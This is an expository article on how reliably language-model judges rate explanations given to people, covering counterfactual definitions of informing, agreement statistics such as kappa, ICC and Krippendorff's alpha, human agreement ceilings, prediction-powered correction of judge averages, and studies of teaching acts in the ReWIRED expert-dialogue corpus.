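# How reliably language models judge the quality of explanations given to people

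## What it means for an explanation to inform someone

An explanation is an attempt by one party, the explainer, to help another, the explainee, understand something. The explainer can be a teacher, a doctor, the writer of a leaflet or an AI system; the explainee here is a person. If the two discuss the subject, their conversation is an explanatory dialogue. Qualified people used to judge whether explanations were good, but this is increasingly done with a model judge, which is a language model (the kind of AI system behind chatbots) prompted or trained to rate a text or a dialogue. Researchers call the practice "LLM-as-a-judge". The model typically receives the explanation, any source material behind it and a rubric, which is a written list of criteria and the possible levels for each, and it returns a score for each criterion.

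Language models appeal as judges mostly because they are cheaper and faster than people. In *Human evaluators vs. LLM-as-a-Judge*, Williams, Rutunda and colleagues (2026) had clinicians and models rate answers to questions from community health workers in Rwanda. Human evaluation cost $9.17 per answer, while the most expensive of the five models cost about $0.12. In *Automating Evaluation of AI Text Generation in Healthcare*, Croxford, Gao and colleagues (2025) compared ratings of summaries of patient records. Physicians took about ten minutes per summary, and the best model took 22 seconds. Models can also help with the volume of checking. Williams and colleagues argue that checking must continue once an AI system is in use, because a system that gives a safe answer today may give an unsafe one tomorrow.

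AI safety researchers are also interested because of scalable oversight, the set of methods for supervising AI systems on work that the supervisor could not check unaided. Suppose an AI system rewrites a bank's payment software, and an engineer has to approve the change without being able to read all of it. The system can explain what it did, or two systems can argue for and against the change, which is known as debate. Both methods depend on making the engineer better able to tell a sound change from a bad one. If thousands of such approvals happen every day, somebody will want a model to judge whether each explanation did that.

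### Informing as a difference

People call an explanation good because it is true, because it reads well, because it leaves them satisfied or because it wins them over. What tutoring and oversight need is something else: that the explanation should *inform*, which is to say raise a person's accuracy on questions about the subject. For an explanation $e$ and a person $i$,

$$\text{informing}(e, i) = \mathbb{E}[\,s_i \mid \text{with } e\,] - \mathbb{E}[\,s_i \mid \text{without } e\,]$$

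where $s_i$ is the person's score on fresh questions and the expectation averages over the questions that might come up and over luck in answering them. Say a leaflet sets out why antibiotics do nothing for a cold. A reader who would have got 40% of the questions right without it, and gets 70% right with it, has gained 0.30.

*Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) defines nearly the same quantity for explanations of a model's predictions. The "behavioral value" of an explanation is the decision-maker's expected score with it minus the expected score without it. In the paper's running example, a physician decides whether to order a biopsy, and the score depends on that decision and on whether the patient has the disease.

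The questions have to be new to the explainer, and the text must not contain their answers word for word. Otherwise an explainer could just give the reader the answers. Answers can be scored as right or wrong, but that misses the change when a reader moves from a lucky guess to a well-founded belief in the same answer. To detect such changes, Guo and colleagues use proper scoring rules. The reader states a probability, and no other probability scores better on average than the one the reader actually believes.

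*A Measure of Explanatory Effectiveness* (Cope and McBurney, 2023) uses the change in the explainee's understanding between the start and end of the exchange. This is easier to observe than the difference between understanding with the explanation and without it, but it also counts what people learn from sitting the first test or from ten minutes' thought. Comparing understanding with and without the explanation avoids this problem. Nobody can both read and not read the same leaflet, however, so researchers hand it out at random and compare group averages. For a single person, the difference depends on a counterfactual that no one observes, and a model judge's verdict that this reader has learned something is at best an estimate of it.

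Even a randomised experiment can overstate how much an explanation's content helps people. Guo and colleagues reanalysed an experiment in which people tried to identify deceptive hotel reviews. Highlighting the words that a standard explanation method marked as important raised accuracy by 0.10. Highlighting random words raised it by 0.07, and the confidence intervals overlap. Random highlights contain no information about why a review is fake, so much of the gain may have come from something else, perhaps closer reading. To tell whether an explanation's content helped, researchers need to compare it with a dummy explanation as well as with no explanation.

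The difference can also be negative. In another reanalysis, people judged whether beer reviews were favourable, and explanations that argued for both possible answers lowered their accuracy by 0.02. A measure with a minimum of zero could not have registered this small loss.

### The same text, different readers

How much an explanation informs someone depends on the reader as well as the text. The leaflet that gained one reader 0.30 gains nothing for a pharmacist who already knows its contents, or for someone who cannot read the language. Some proposed measures give the same result for every reader. For example, *Measuring Information in Text Explanations* (2023) treats an explanation as a set of communication channels and measures the information it carries about a model's input ("relevance") and about the result being explained ("predictive informativeness").

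Xu, Zhao and colleagues (2020), in *A Theory of Usable Information Under Computational Constraints*, show where such measures go wrong for an observer of limited means. Take intercepted messages in cipher. By the standard measure, which comes from Claude Shannon's information theory, they hold as much information about the enemy's plans as the plain text does, because an observer with unlimited computing power could decrypt them. To anybody else they are close to useless. The remedy is to define information relative to a set $\mathcal{V}$ of prediction methods that the observer is able to use:

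$$I_{\mathcal{V}}(X \to Y) = H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing) - H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$$

Here $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid X)$ is the smallest average error (on a logarithmic scale) those methods can reach when predicting $Y$ from $X$, and $H_{\mathcal{V}}(Y \mid \varnothing)$ is the smallest they can reach without $X$. Decrypting the messages increases the difference between the two, although it adds no new fact. Similarly, a good explainer makes the information in a textbook easier to use for a student who already has the book.

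Guo and colleagues prove a companion result. If an explanation derives wholly from material that the reader already has, an ideal reasoner gains nothing from it. Explanations of that sort help only because people cannot extract everything for themselves. (A teacher who supplies a fact the student lacked is another matter, since that would help an ideal reasoner too.)

Usable information is never negative, because Xu and colleagues require that the observer always be able to ignore $X$. This property does not carry over to people, who cannot reliably ignore a misleading page.

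### Hard cases

A correct proof informs a specialist, but a reader who cannot follow it learns almost nothing beyond the fact that the theorem holds, and learns that only by trusting the author. Whether this counts as being informed depends on the reader's questions. It does if they only want to know which theorems are true, but not if they want to know why this one is true or whether it still holds without one of its assumptions. How much an explanation informs someone therefore has no definite value until the range of questions is fixed, and people who disagree over whether an explanation "worked" may simply have different questions in mind.

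A clear but false explanation can do more harm than a muddled one, because a reader who follows it will give the wrong answer with confidence instead of continuing to guess. *Rubrik's Cube* (Galvan-Sosa, Gaudeau and colleagues, 2025) presents a rubric for explanations that separates language (grammar, word choice, cohesion) from content, because language models sometimes write text that is good only on the surface. A false explanation can still help the reader, though. The picture of the atom as a small solar system is wrong, but a fourteen-year-old who learns it will probably answer more questions correctly than before, at least among the questions that fourteen-year-olds meet. Truth enters the definition through the answer key used to check the reader's answers. Someone must therefore have that key, which is a problem in the very situations that call for scalable oversight.

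A polished explanation of what the reader already knew has no value. It is probably the easiest case to mistake for success, because it is accurate and well ordered, and the reader agrees with all of it. The reanalyses by Guo and colleagues suggest how much an explanation's value depends on the reader's starting point. People were poor at spotting deceptive reviews unaided, and explanations helped them. When people judged whether a review was favourable, most of the explanations added almost nothing to what their unaided judgments already reflected, and accuracy barely improved. The resulting recommendation is to test some people without explanations first, to find out where there is room to improve. A human or model rater who sees only the text has to guess how well people would do without it.

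An explanation can also persuade people without helping them understand. In *I understand, but*, Zaninello, Bodlović and colleagues (2025) use a common philosophical distinction between arguments, which offer evidence for a claim in doubt, and explanations, which account for something both sides accept. For example, a doctor may want an explanation of a patient's dark urine, but an argument for the diagnosis of haemolytic anaemia, a disease that destroys red blood cells. In practice, the two overlap. The most elaborate type of explanation in the rubric by Galvan-Sosa and colleagues is meant to persuade and includes appeals to feeling.

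Suppose a patient accepts a correct diagnosis because the explainer sounds confident. The patient now knows what is wrong, but might have accepted a mistaken diagnosis just as readily. A better check of whether the explanation informed the patient is to ask about things the explainer didn't cover, such as which symptom should send the patient back to hospital or what test result would have pointed to another disease. Merely accepting the diagnosis does little to help the patient answer these questions. An overseer who can only approve or reject is in effect answering one question per case, so a fair test of whether explanations inform overseers has to cover many cases, including some where the explainer is wrong.

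### Explanation as a text and as an activity

All of these cases treat the explanation as a finished text. *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence* (Miller, 2017), a survey of social science research on explanation, distinguishes working out the causes of an event, the explanation that results, and the social process of passing that knowledge to someone else. *Human and LLM-based Assessment of Teaching Acts in Expert-led Explanatory Dialogues* (Anagnostopoulou, Feldhus and colleagues, 2025) takes a similar distinction from Kulgemeyer, a researcher in science education. An explanation can be whatever connects a phenomenon to the thing that accounts for it, or an activity whose goal is to "engender understanding". The paper's data are transcripts of this activity. An expert explains one topic, such as black holes, to a child, a teenager, an undergraduate, a graduate student and a fellow expert,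 so the transcripts contain no single explanation of black holes to rate.

Miller uses an invented example to show why the person asking for an explanation matters so much. A program labels a picture as a spider, and a user asks why it chose spider instead of beetle. The useful answer is that the animal has eight legs, while a beetle has six. The user then objects that an octopus can have eight legs too, and the leg count doesn't explain why the program chose spider over octopus. People ask why one thing happened rather than another, and which cause is worth mentioning depends on the alternative they have in mind.

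The definition of informing also covers conversations, but there the comparison is between having access to the explainer and not having it. This is because a different explainee would have asked different things and so produced a different conversation. Dialogues also give a model judge evidence that a text lacks, since they include the explainee's own words. Zaninello and colleagues' scheme for labelling an explainee's turns separates asserting understanding ("I understand") from demonstrating it ("I understand. So..."). Only a demonstration is strong evidence, because many people say they understand out of politeness.

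### Four yardsticks

Since nobody observes informing directly in an individual, studies rely on stand-ins, and four of them recur.

Expert ratings come from people with relevant training who read the explanation and score it. Experts can catch errors and omissions that a novice would miss. Their scores don't measure the explanation's effect on actual readers, because the expert has to imagine the reader, and expertise may make that harder. Miller warns that the people who understand a model's decisions best are badly placed to judge whether an explanation is useful to a lay user. A model judge that agreed perfectly with such experts would repeat any mistakes they make about what is useful to lay users.

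The recipient's own rating of an explanation is easy to collect and directly measures satisfaction. It is also good for identifying confusion, since people who say they are lost often are. Its weakness is that people can be wrong about whether they understand, a point that *Towards a Characterization of Explainable Systems* (2019) makes in defining explanation. Cope and McBurney list the feeling of understanding as one of four accounts of understanding, alongside having a compact and accurate description, being able to use the information, and connecting it with what one already knows. Their formula multiplies the rest by the person's self-report, which is either 0 or 1, so someone who could pass every test but modestly denies understanding scores zero. That seems wrong for the purpose here, because a self-report is evidence of whether an explanation informed someone, not part of being informed.

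Tested understanding is what a person can answer or do after the explanation. If the test includes a randomly chosen comparison group, it can estimate how much the explanation informed people, in roughly the sense defined here. Without one, a high score may reflect only what the person already knew. A test also measures only what its questions cover, and if they closely follow the explanation's wording, a reader can pass by remembering phrases.

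Later use, or transfer, means applying what one learned to a new kind of problem, or to real work weeks later. If an engineer catches a fault in a later software change that nobody explained, that is stronger evidence of learning than any quiz result. Transfer is the measure closest to the purpose of explanations, but it is also the hardest to interpret. An engineer who catches the fault may have asked a colleague or looked the matter up in the meantime, and one who catches nothing may not have encountered any faults.

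## How agreement with expert annotators is measured

Researchers usually test a model judge by comparing its ratings with those that expert annotators give the same explanations. They then summarize the agreement as a single number, which depends heavily on the statistic they choose. The same ratings can give 0.84 on one statistic and 0.11 on another.

### Agreement on pass or fail

The simplest statistic is raw agreement, the share of items to which both raters give the same label. Suppose an expert and a judge each mark 100 explanations as pass or fail, with this result:

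| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
|---|---|---|
| Expert passes | 82 | 8 |
| Expert fails | 8 | 2 |

They agree on 84 explanations, so raw agreement is 84%. But both of them pass nearly everything, and two raters who do that will agree most of the time whatever they are reading. If the judge had picked its 90 passes at random, it would still have matched the expert on about 82 explanations ($0.9 \times 0.9 + 0.1 \times 0.1 = 0.82$). Cohen's kappa corrects for this:

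$$\kappa = \frac{p_o - p_e}{1 - p_e} = \frac{0.84 - 0.82}{1 - 0.82} \approx 0.11$$

Here $p_o$ is the raw agreement, and $p_e$ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each rater uses each label. A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means agreement no better than chance, and a negative value means agreement worse than chance. In this example, the low kappa reflects the judge's performance better than raw agreement does, because the judge failed only 2 of the 10 explanations that the expert failed. A judge that passed all 100 explanations without reading them would have higher raw agreement (90%) but a kappa of 0.

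Real model judges show similar gaps between raw agreement and kappa. Norman, Rivera and Hughes (2026), in *Reliability without Validity*, ran 21 models on three sets of labelled comparisons. On JudgeBench, where the labels record which answer is objectively correct, OpenAI's GPT-4o had a raw agreement of 67% and a kappa of 0.31, while Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 had 96% and 0.88. On MT-Bench, which records people's preferences between chatbot answers, raw agreement exceeded kappa by 34 to 41 points for every model, partly because the raw figure leaves out ties.

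Kappa is also flawed, because it depends on how common bad explanations are. If a judge passes 90% of the good explanations and fails 90% of the bad ones, its kappa is 0.80 when half of all explanations are bad but only 0.24 when 2% are, although it tells them apart equally well in both cases. *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for this reason and reports two alternatives, PABAK and Gwet's AC1, which assume less agreement by chance when one label dominates. PABAK defines chance agreement as the agreement expected if each rater tossed a fair coin, which is one of several definitions of chance in *Measuring Agreement in Diagnostics*. However, these alternatives can give a poor judge a high score. In the example of 100 explanations, the judge that missed eight of the ten bad ones has a PABAK of 0.68 and an AC1 of 0.80.

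*Balanced Accuracy* (2025) argues that chance correction is irrelevant when the true labels are known, and recommends averaging the judge's success rates on good and bad items. The judge in the example passes 91% of the good explanations and catches 20% of the bad ones, so its balanced accuracy is 56%, barely above the 50% it would get by passing everything. Balanced accuracy is a fairer summary, but an expert's opinion of an explanation is not a known truth, and the average would be the same if the two rates were swapped. It is best to publish both rates or the whole table.

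Results also depend on which expert opinion counts as the reference. The review *LLM-as-a-Judge in Healthcare* (2026) found raw agreement with experts between 0.66 and 0.96 across 13 studies, with a median of 0.83. In one study, the judge agreed with at least one expert on 83% of items, but with the majority of experts on only 51%. When experts disagree, a judge can easily match one of them by chance.

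### Agreement on a scale

Many rubrics use a score, often from 1 to 5, so the size of each disagreement also matters. Suppose an expert gives four explanations 1, 2, 3 and 4, and a judge gives them 2, 3, 4 and 5. The judge has put them in the right order but scored each one a point too high.

Pearson correlation measures how closely two raters' scores follow a straight line when plotted against each other. Spearman correlation does the same with ranks, so it measures only whether the raters order the explanations alike. Both can be high even when the raters give different scores. *A multicentric validation study of a novel home sleep apnea test* gives a medical example. A device that always reported double the true number of breathing interruptions per hour, plus ten, would have a Pearson correlation of 1 with the truth but be of little use to a doctor. *Judge's Verdict* (Han, Titericz and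 colleagues, 2025) describes a hypothetical judge that consistently scores answers 0.3 points too low. Its correlation with human raters is 0.95, but its kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance, is only 0.45.

The intraclass correlation (ICC) is the share of the variation in scores that comes from real differences between the explanations:

$$\text{ICC} = \frac{\sigma^2_{\text{items}}}{\sigma^2_{\text{items}} + \sigma^2_{\text{raters}} + \sigma^2_{\text{error}}}$$

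The "absolute agreement" form includes the term $\sigma^2_{\text{raters}}$, which captures differences in how generous the raters are overall, and the "consistency" form omits it. *Intraclass correlation* (Liljequist, Elfving and Skavberg Roaldsen, 2019) recommends computing both, because a consistency value above the absolute one is a sign of systematic bias.

Ordinary kappa treats a 4 against a 5 as no better than a 1 against a 5. Weighted kappa gives partial credit for near misses, usually according to the squared distance between the scores. Fleiss' kappa extends the idea to more than two raters. It takes the share of rater pairs that agree on each item, and it estimates chance agreement from everybody's labels pooled together. Krippendorff's alpha starts from disagreement instead:

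$$\alpha = 1 - \frac{D_o}{D_e}$$

where $D_o$ is the average disagreement between raters on the same item and $D_e$ is what it would be if the scores were shuffled among the items. Alpha works with any number of raters and with missing ratings, and researchers can choose how to measure the distance between two scores. On the four explanations, these statistics come out as follows:

| Statistic | Value for the generous judge | What a good value can hide |
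|---|---|---|
| Raw agreement | 0% | Matches by luck, and failure on a rare label |
| Cohen's kappa | −0.23 | Which kind of error the judge makes |
| Fleiss' kappa | −0.28 | One rater who is out of line with the rest |
| Weighted kappa (squared distance) | 0.71 | Frequent small errors, such as those around a pass mark |
| Krippendorff's alpha (squared distance) | 0.71 | The same, and one rater who is out of line |
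| ICC, absolute agreement | 0.77 | Moderate errors, if the items differ widely in quality |
| ICC, consistency | 1.00 | Constant leniency or harshness |
| Pearson correlation | 1.00 | Constant leniency, and a stretched or squeezed scale |
| Spearman correlation | 1.00 | Any distortion that leaves the order intact |

Several of these values also depend on how much the explanations vary in quality. If the expert had given 2, 2, 3 and 3, and the judge had again added one point to each, the absolute ICC would fall from 0.77 to 0.40, even though the judge's error would be the same. *M-GATE* (2026), a benchmark of multilingual writing and translation, uses a validation sample spread evenly across high and low scores, although most scores in practice are near the top, and describes this as the more stringent test. It is more stringent for exact agreement, which is easy to reach when almost everything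 deserves a 5. But a wide spread usually makes high values of alpha and the correlations easier to reach.

The right statistic depends on how people will use the ratings. *BenGER* (2026), a benchmark of legal reasoning in German law, uses correlations because its purpose is to rank systems. It also uses the mean absolute error to show how far the judge's grades are from human ones, and kappa to measure agreement on pass or fail. Someone comparing two tutoring programs mostly needs the judge to rank them correctly, but an overseer who must approve or reject needs the judge to be right near the threshold, and a correlation gives little assurance of that.

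### The human ceiling

Experts also disagree with one another, so a judge's agreement with them is hard to interpret without knowing how much they agree among themselves, which is called the human ceiling. In *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement*, Yang, Hou and Yang (2026) audited a panel of model judges on four datasets and calculated this ceiling by leaving out one annotator at a time. On PandaLM, which compares pairs of answers to everyday instructions, the best judge had a kappa of 0.753, well below the human ceiling of 0.920. On 200 technical questions from the benchmark by Han and colleagues, the best judge had a lower kappa, 0.620, but this was above the human ceiling of 0.562.

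A judge can exceed the ceiling because the experts' own mistakes lower it. Suppose half of all explanations are good, and each expert independently labels 80% of them correctly. Two experts will then agree on 68%, for a kappa of 0.36. A judge that was always right would agree with either expert on 80%, for a kappa of 0.60. A judge above the ceiling may therefore be more accurate than a typical expert. It may also have learned habits that the experts share, such as giving higher marks to a polished style. A lead of 0.06 may also be luck, given 200 items and a judge chosen as the best of several after the fact. Han and colleagues found that four of 54 models agreed with people more than people usually agree with one another, and suggest that this could mean either better reliability or an oversimplified view of complex cases.

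The judge and the experts have to be compared against the same reference. It is easier to agree with a panel than with one person, because individual errors tend to cancel out. If three experts who are each right 80% of the time vote, the majority is right 90% of the time. A fourth expert of the same skill has a kappa of 0.48 with that majority, compared with 0.36 with any single colleague. A study that measures the judge against a panel but the experts against each other therefore overstates how well the judge does relative to the experts.

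The ceiling also depends on which items are rated and how agreement is computed. Han and colleagues report an average kappa of 0.801 between human raters over their whole benchmark of 1,994 items, compared with the 0.562 on the 200 technical questions. Low agreement can also have causes other than differences between people. Feng, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are We on the Right Way to Assessing LLM-as-a-Judge?*, tested whether verdicts on pairs of answers stayed the same when the answers were reordered. On complex tasks, human evaluators' verdicts were inconsistent for about a third of the pairs.

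### Experts, crowd workers and models on the same conversations

Kumar, Poungpeth and colleagues (2025) focus on the human ceiling in *When Large Language Models are Reliable for Judging Empathic Communication*. Three experts, a group of crowd workers (people paid for short online tasks) and three language models rated 200 text conversations in which one person describes a personal problem and another offers support. The ratings covered 21 questions from four rating schemes. Rating emotional support is similar to rating explanations, because the rater has to judge from the text what one person did for another.

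The median weighted kappa was 0.58 between pairs of experts, 0.60 between the experts and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, and 0.33 between the experts and crowd workers. (The paper's discussion gives 0.20 for crowd workers, but its table of results yields 0.33.) The model had the advantage described above, because Kumar and colleagues compared it with the median of three experts but compared the experts with each other individually. It is therefore safer to say that the model came close to expert reliability than that it matched it. The crowd workers had the same advantage and still did much worse, partly because they were more generous than the experts on 18 of the 21 questions.

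Agreement varied widely between questions, which the medians don't show. Experts agreed well when they could point to something in the text. On whether the supporter encouraged the other person to say more, the median kappa was 0.69 among experts and 0.86 for the model. On whether the supporter showed understanding by paraphrasing, the figures were 0.43 and 0.59. The model was generally reliable where experts were. The clearest exception was the question of whether the supporter dismissed the other person's emotions, where experts reached 0.49 and the model 0.17. This matters because harmful replies are the most important ones for an automated check to find.

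Kumar and colleagues also show how the choice of cut-off can inflate agreement. In one scheme, raters answered nine questions on a seven-point scale. If researchers convert those scores to yes or no and choose the cut-off freely, they can get a perfect F1 score (an accuracy measure that combines false alarms and misses) on all nine. Most weighted kappas in the study were between 0.4 and 0.6.

For six of those nine questions, Kumar and colleagues also had ratings from the people who had received the support. On these six, the experts' median agreement with the recipients was 0.11, compared with 0.33 for the crowd workers. Kumar and colleagues warn that crowd workers and recipients may both inflate their ratings out of politeness, which would make their ratings similar even if they didn't otherwise agree. Even so, the experts' ratings were a poor predictor of the recipients'. Recipients can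 misjudge how well they understand an explanation, but that is a reason to test their understanding rather than to trust the expert.

### Whether the same score means the same reasons

Two raters can both give an explanation 3 out of 5, one because it contains an error and the other because it is too long. *Beyond Agreement* (Cotoranu, 2026) examined such differences by collecting written justifications as well as scores from two cybersecurity experts and two language models, who rated 71 short explanations with the same rubric. The study compared the justifications by meaning and by the structure of the information they contained. The models' justifications were more similar to each other in meaning and varied less in structure. The experts' justifications varied more, even when both experts gave the same score.

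The study is small and exploratory, and its results can be interpreted in more than one way. The experts may have noticed different faults, in which case two experts would be more useful than one. The models may have written similar justifications because they learned from similar text. For both people and models, a written justification may also differ from the actual reason for the score. Still, the result is a good reason not to treat matching scores as evidence that raters judged an explanation in the same way.

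Agreement among models is weak evidence of accuracy if they make the same mistakes. In *M-GATE*, three model judges agreed with each other more (alpha 0.82) than three human annotators did (0.69). Yang and colleagues asked one small model, Qwen3-1.7B, to judge difficult pairs of answers repeatedly. Taking the majority of five votes raised accuracy only from 46.3% to 48.2%, because the errors on repeated votes were almost perfectly correlated. A model can also be consistent but biased. Norman and colleagues found that another small model, Qwen 3 8B, had a reliability of 0.992 across repeated runs, yet it had the strongest bias of all 21 models towards answers in a particular position.

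Low agreement is just as hard to interpret. In *LLM Judges Can Encode More About Summary Quality Than Their Scores Report*, Haldar, Cho and colleagues (2026) had two models score news summaries and compared the scores with the median of three experts' scores. Alpha was between 0.48 and 0.64 for coherence, relevance and consistency with the source, but for fluency it was −0.42 for one model and −0.11 for the other. The rubric asked for text without formatting problems, and all of the summaries were in lower case. The models may have lowered their fluency scores for this while the experts ignored it.

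Haldar and colleagues then trained simple classifiers on the models' internal activations to predict the experts' ratings. For fluency, these classifiers reached an alpha of about 0.6 with the experts. So the models held information about fluency that their scores did not reflect, although the classifiers had the advantage of learning from expert ratings how experts use the scale. For one of the two models, the researchers also looked up existing descriptions of the internal features that tracked the expert ratings. The descriptions mentioned numbers and code but none of the qualities in the rubric, so it is hard to see in them the reasons an expert would give.

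A language model and an expert can agree on one dataset for different reasons and then disagree on another. If the model relies on length and the expert on accuracy, they will agree only where the longer explanations are also the more accurate ones. High agreement on one dataset is therefore weak evidence of high agreement on another. Among the 21 model judges that Norman and colleagues tested, Meta's Llama 3.3 70B had the fifth-highest kappa on preferences in MT-Bench but the second-lowest on correctness in JudgeBench.

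### Correcting a judge's average with a small expert sample

Even a judge with poor agreement can be useful if the goal is an average. Suppose a company has 10,000 explanations and wants to know what share of them experts would pass, but can only afford 200 expert verdicts. The judge passes 88% of the 10,000. The company draws 200 at random for experts to check, with these results:

| | Judge passes | Judge fails |
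|---|---|---|
| Experts pass | 59% | 2% |
| Experts fail | 28% | 11% |

On these 200 the judge passes 87% and the experts pass 61%, so the judge is 26 points too generous. (Leniency of this sort is common when the question is whether an explanation is correct.) Prediction-powered inference, a method introduced by Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2023), in *Prediction-Powered Inference*, subtracts this error from the judge's overall average. In the notation of Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, the estimate is

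$$\hat{\theta} = \hat{p} - \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}(\hat{Y}_j - Y_j) = 0.88 - (0.87 - 0.61) = 0.62$$

where $\hat{p}$ is the judge's pass rate on the large set, $m$ is the number of checked items, and $\hat{Y}_j$ and $Y_j$ are the judge's and the experts' verdicts on item $j$, with 1 for a pass and 0 for a fail. The corrected rate is 62%. The method needs no assumptions about how the judge works or what kinds of mistakes it makes.

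The correction is uncertain because it rests on only 200 items. The judge and the experts disagree on 30% of them, so the variance of the difference between their verdicts is $0.30 - 0.26^2 \approx 0.232$. Dividing by 200, and adding a tiny amount for the uncertainty in the judge's own average, gives a 95% margin of about 6.7 points either way. If the company had used only the 200 expert verdicts, its estimate would have been 61% with a margin of 6.8 points, so adding the judge's 10,000 verdicts barely narrowed the margin.

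If the judge disagreed with the experts on only 10% of the items, and erred almost equally often in each direction, the margin would shrink to about 4.5 points. Reaching that margin with expert verdicts alone would take well over 400 of them. With a worse judge, the original method can give a wider interval than the expert labels alone, as *PPI++* (2023) points out, although *Demystifying Prediction Powered Inference* (2026) says that poor predictions merely fail to improve the estimate. *PPI++* solves this problem by adjusting how much weight the judge receives. In the example, the best weight is about one half, which brings the margin to 6.3 points, the same improvement as about 30 extra expert checks would give.

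The company also has to choose the 200 items at random from the 10,000, and it must not have used them to develop the judge. If it checks last year's explanations and applies the correction to this year's, the answer can be wrong. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an older correction for such cases. It uses the share of good items that the judge passes ($q_1$) and the share of bad items that it fails ($q_0$):

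$$\hat{\theta} = \frac{\hat{p} + q_0 - 1}{q_0 + q_1 - 1}$$

This remains correct even if the proportion of good explanations changes between the two sets, as long as the judge's two success rates stay the same. However, the estimate is less precise. The judge in the example passes 97% of the good explanations but fails only 28% of the bad ones, and the formula gives 65%, with a margin of roughly 16 points. Chen and colleagues prove that prediction-powered inference always has a smaller variance than this formula when the checked items are a random sample.

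The trusted verdict in these formulas can also come from tests of readers. A researcher could test readers on 200 of the explanations and correct the judge's average towards their results, which would bring the estimate closer to what people understood. Either check improves only the average. In the example, experts would fail about a third of the explanations that the judge passed, but a researcher could not tell which ones from the corrected rate.

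## Model ratings of explanatory dialogues

In *5 Levels*, a video series by the magazine *Wired*, an expert explains a topic such as black holes to five people, from a child to a colleague. Researchers like the series because the explainer and the topic stay the same while the explainee's knowledge changes. Wachsmuth and Alshomary (2022), in *Mama Always Had a Way of Explaining Things So I Could Understand*, turned it into a collection of 65 dialogues on 13 topics, including blockchain, sleep and gravity. The dialogues contain 1,550 turns, and the explainers' turns are on average twice as long as the explainees'.

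Five freelance editors labelled what each turn was about and what it did in the conversation. Their agreement, measured by Fleiss' kappa, ranged from 0.35 to 0.49 depending on the type of label. Statements that give information rose from 34.0% of turns in conversations with children to 52.9% with colleagues, and turns about related topics rose from 8.4% to 30.9%. Turns that give feedback fell from 25.6% to 9.5%. Questions that check what the other person knows or has understood also became less common as the listener's knowledge increased.

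The transcripts omit whatever the expert showed on camera. The word that most distinguishes explainers' speech from explainees' is "here", which may mean that explainers were often pointing at something. *Wired* also staged the conversations in a studio and seems to have cut them slightly.

Anagnostopoulou and colleagues doubled the collection to 130 dialogues on 26 topics and named it ReWIRED. Black holes appear twice, with different experts, and the chess dialogues use levels of playing skill instead of education. They used the collection to study two tasks that a language model might take over from a teacher: labelling what the explainer is doing and rating the quality of the explanation.

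### Labelling teaching acts

Four annotators, each with a Master of Education or equivalent degree and classroom experience, labelled passages in the transcripts with nine "teaching acts": assessing prior knowledge, proposing the steps of the lesson, giving the explainee something to try, prompting reflection, stating knowledge, comparing, generalising, testing understanding, and managing engagement. Passages can overlap, and more than half of the turns contain more than one act.

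Two teachers annotated each half of the collection, and agreement was moderate, with a kappa of 0.44. In one example, one teacher labelled a turn as a statement of knowledge, while the other divided it into a comparison and a generalisation. To settle such disagreements, the researchers added a third set of labels, which non-experts had made for an earlier version of the corpus, and merged all three into a single reference. They then measured how well language models could reproduce it:

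| Model | Method | Average F1 over the nine acts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | Prompt with examples, three output formats | 42% to 74% |
| Gemini 1.5 Flash | Prompt with examples, two output formats | 58% to 75% |
| Gemini 1.5 Pro | Prompt with examples, two output formats | 48% to 76% |
| BERT, a much smaller and older model | Fine-tuned (trained further on labelled dialogues) | 84% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Fine-tuned, two output formats | 97% to 99% |

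The prompted models' results partly reflect formatting. GPT-4o did worst when it had to return its labels in JSON format, because the output was often malformed. But the prompted models had help they wouldn't have with a new transcript, since their examples were usually the three preceding turns of the same dialogue with the reference labels attached. Even so, Gemini 1.5 Pro in its better format reached 87% on statements of knowledge but only 54% on tests of understanding, the act that bears most directly on whether an explanation has informed anyone.

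These models are also old, and the label definitions may matter as much as the model. In *EduFair-Bench* (2026), after four workshops to refine the rubric, a newer prompted model agreed with annotators at 0.79 to 1.00 on five teaching labels.

GPT-4o-mini scored 99% against the merged labels, but it agrees with individual teachers less often than that. Two teachers often chose different labels for the same passage (kappa of 0.44), and any single label then contradicts at least one of them. The score does show that the merged labels follow a pattern regular enough for a model to learn, which could be useful to somebody who wants thousands of similar transcripts labelled in the same style. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues offer a similar explanation, noting that the fine-tuned model saw many examples of merged labels, whereas the teachers began with instructions and a few examples.

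The high score may also partly reflect how the data were divided. When Wachsmuth and Alshomary trained BERT to label turns in the original collection, it reached an average F1 of only 0.43 to 0.52, although their annotators agreed with each other about as much as the teachers did. They tested it each time on a topic that was absent from the training data. Anagnostopoulou and colleagues say that they followed this setup, but they divided the data into five parts instead of 13 and do not specify whether they kept all the dialogues on a topic together. If they didn't, the models may have trained on parts of the same conversations that they later labeled. The two studies use different labels and score them differently, so the comparison is only suggestive.

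### Thirteen measures of quality

A list of teaching acts is a weak measure of quality, because an explainer can test understanding with a pointless question. In *Towards Modeling and Evaluating Instructional Explanations in Teacher-Student Dialogues*, Anagnostopoulou and colleagues measured quality with an extended version of IXQuisite, a set of measures from Feldhus (2024). It has six "function" measures of what the explainer does and seven "form" measures of the explanation's language and organisation.

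| Measure | What it looks for | Counting rule |
|---|---|---|
| *Function* | | |
| Prior knowledge | Asking what the explainee knows or is interested in | Text labelled as assessing prior knowledge |
| Misconceptions | Addressing common misconceptions | Text labelled as reflection |
| Rule, then example | Stating the concept, then illustrating it | A statement of knowledge followed directly by something to try |
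| Example, then rule | Deriving the rule from examples | The same acts in the opposite order |
| Analogy | Explaining how an example or analogy relates to the concept | Text labelled as comparison |
| Understanding | Testing the explainee's understanding | Text labelled as testing understanding |
| *Form* | | |
| Minimal explanation | Avoiding redundancy and overload | Frequency of named entities |
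| Lexical complexity | Difficulty of the words | Frequency of difficult words |
| Synonym density | Consistent terminology | Frequency of synonyms for the main terms |
| Teaching model | Acts in the order that teaching theory prescribes | Number of changes needed to reach that order |
| Adaptation | Building on the explainee's knowledge and interests | Inverse frequency of synonyms |
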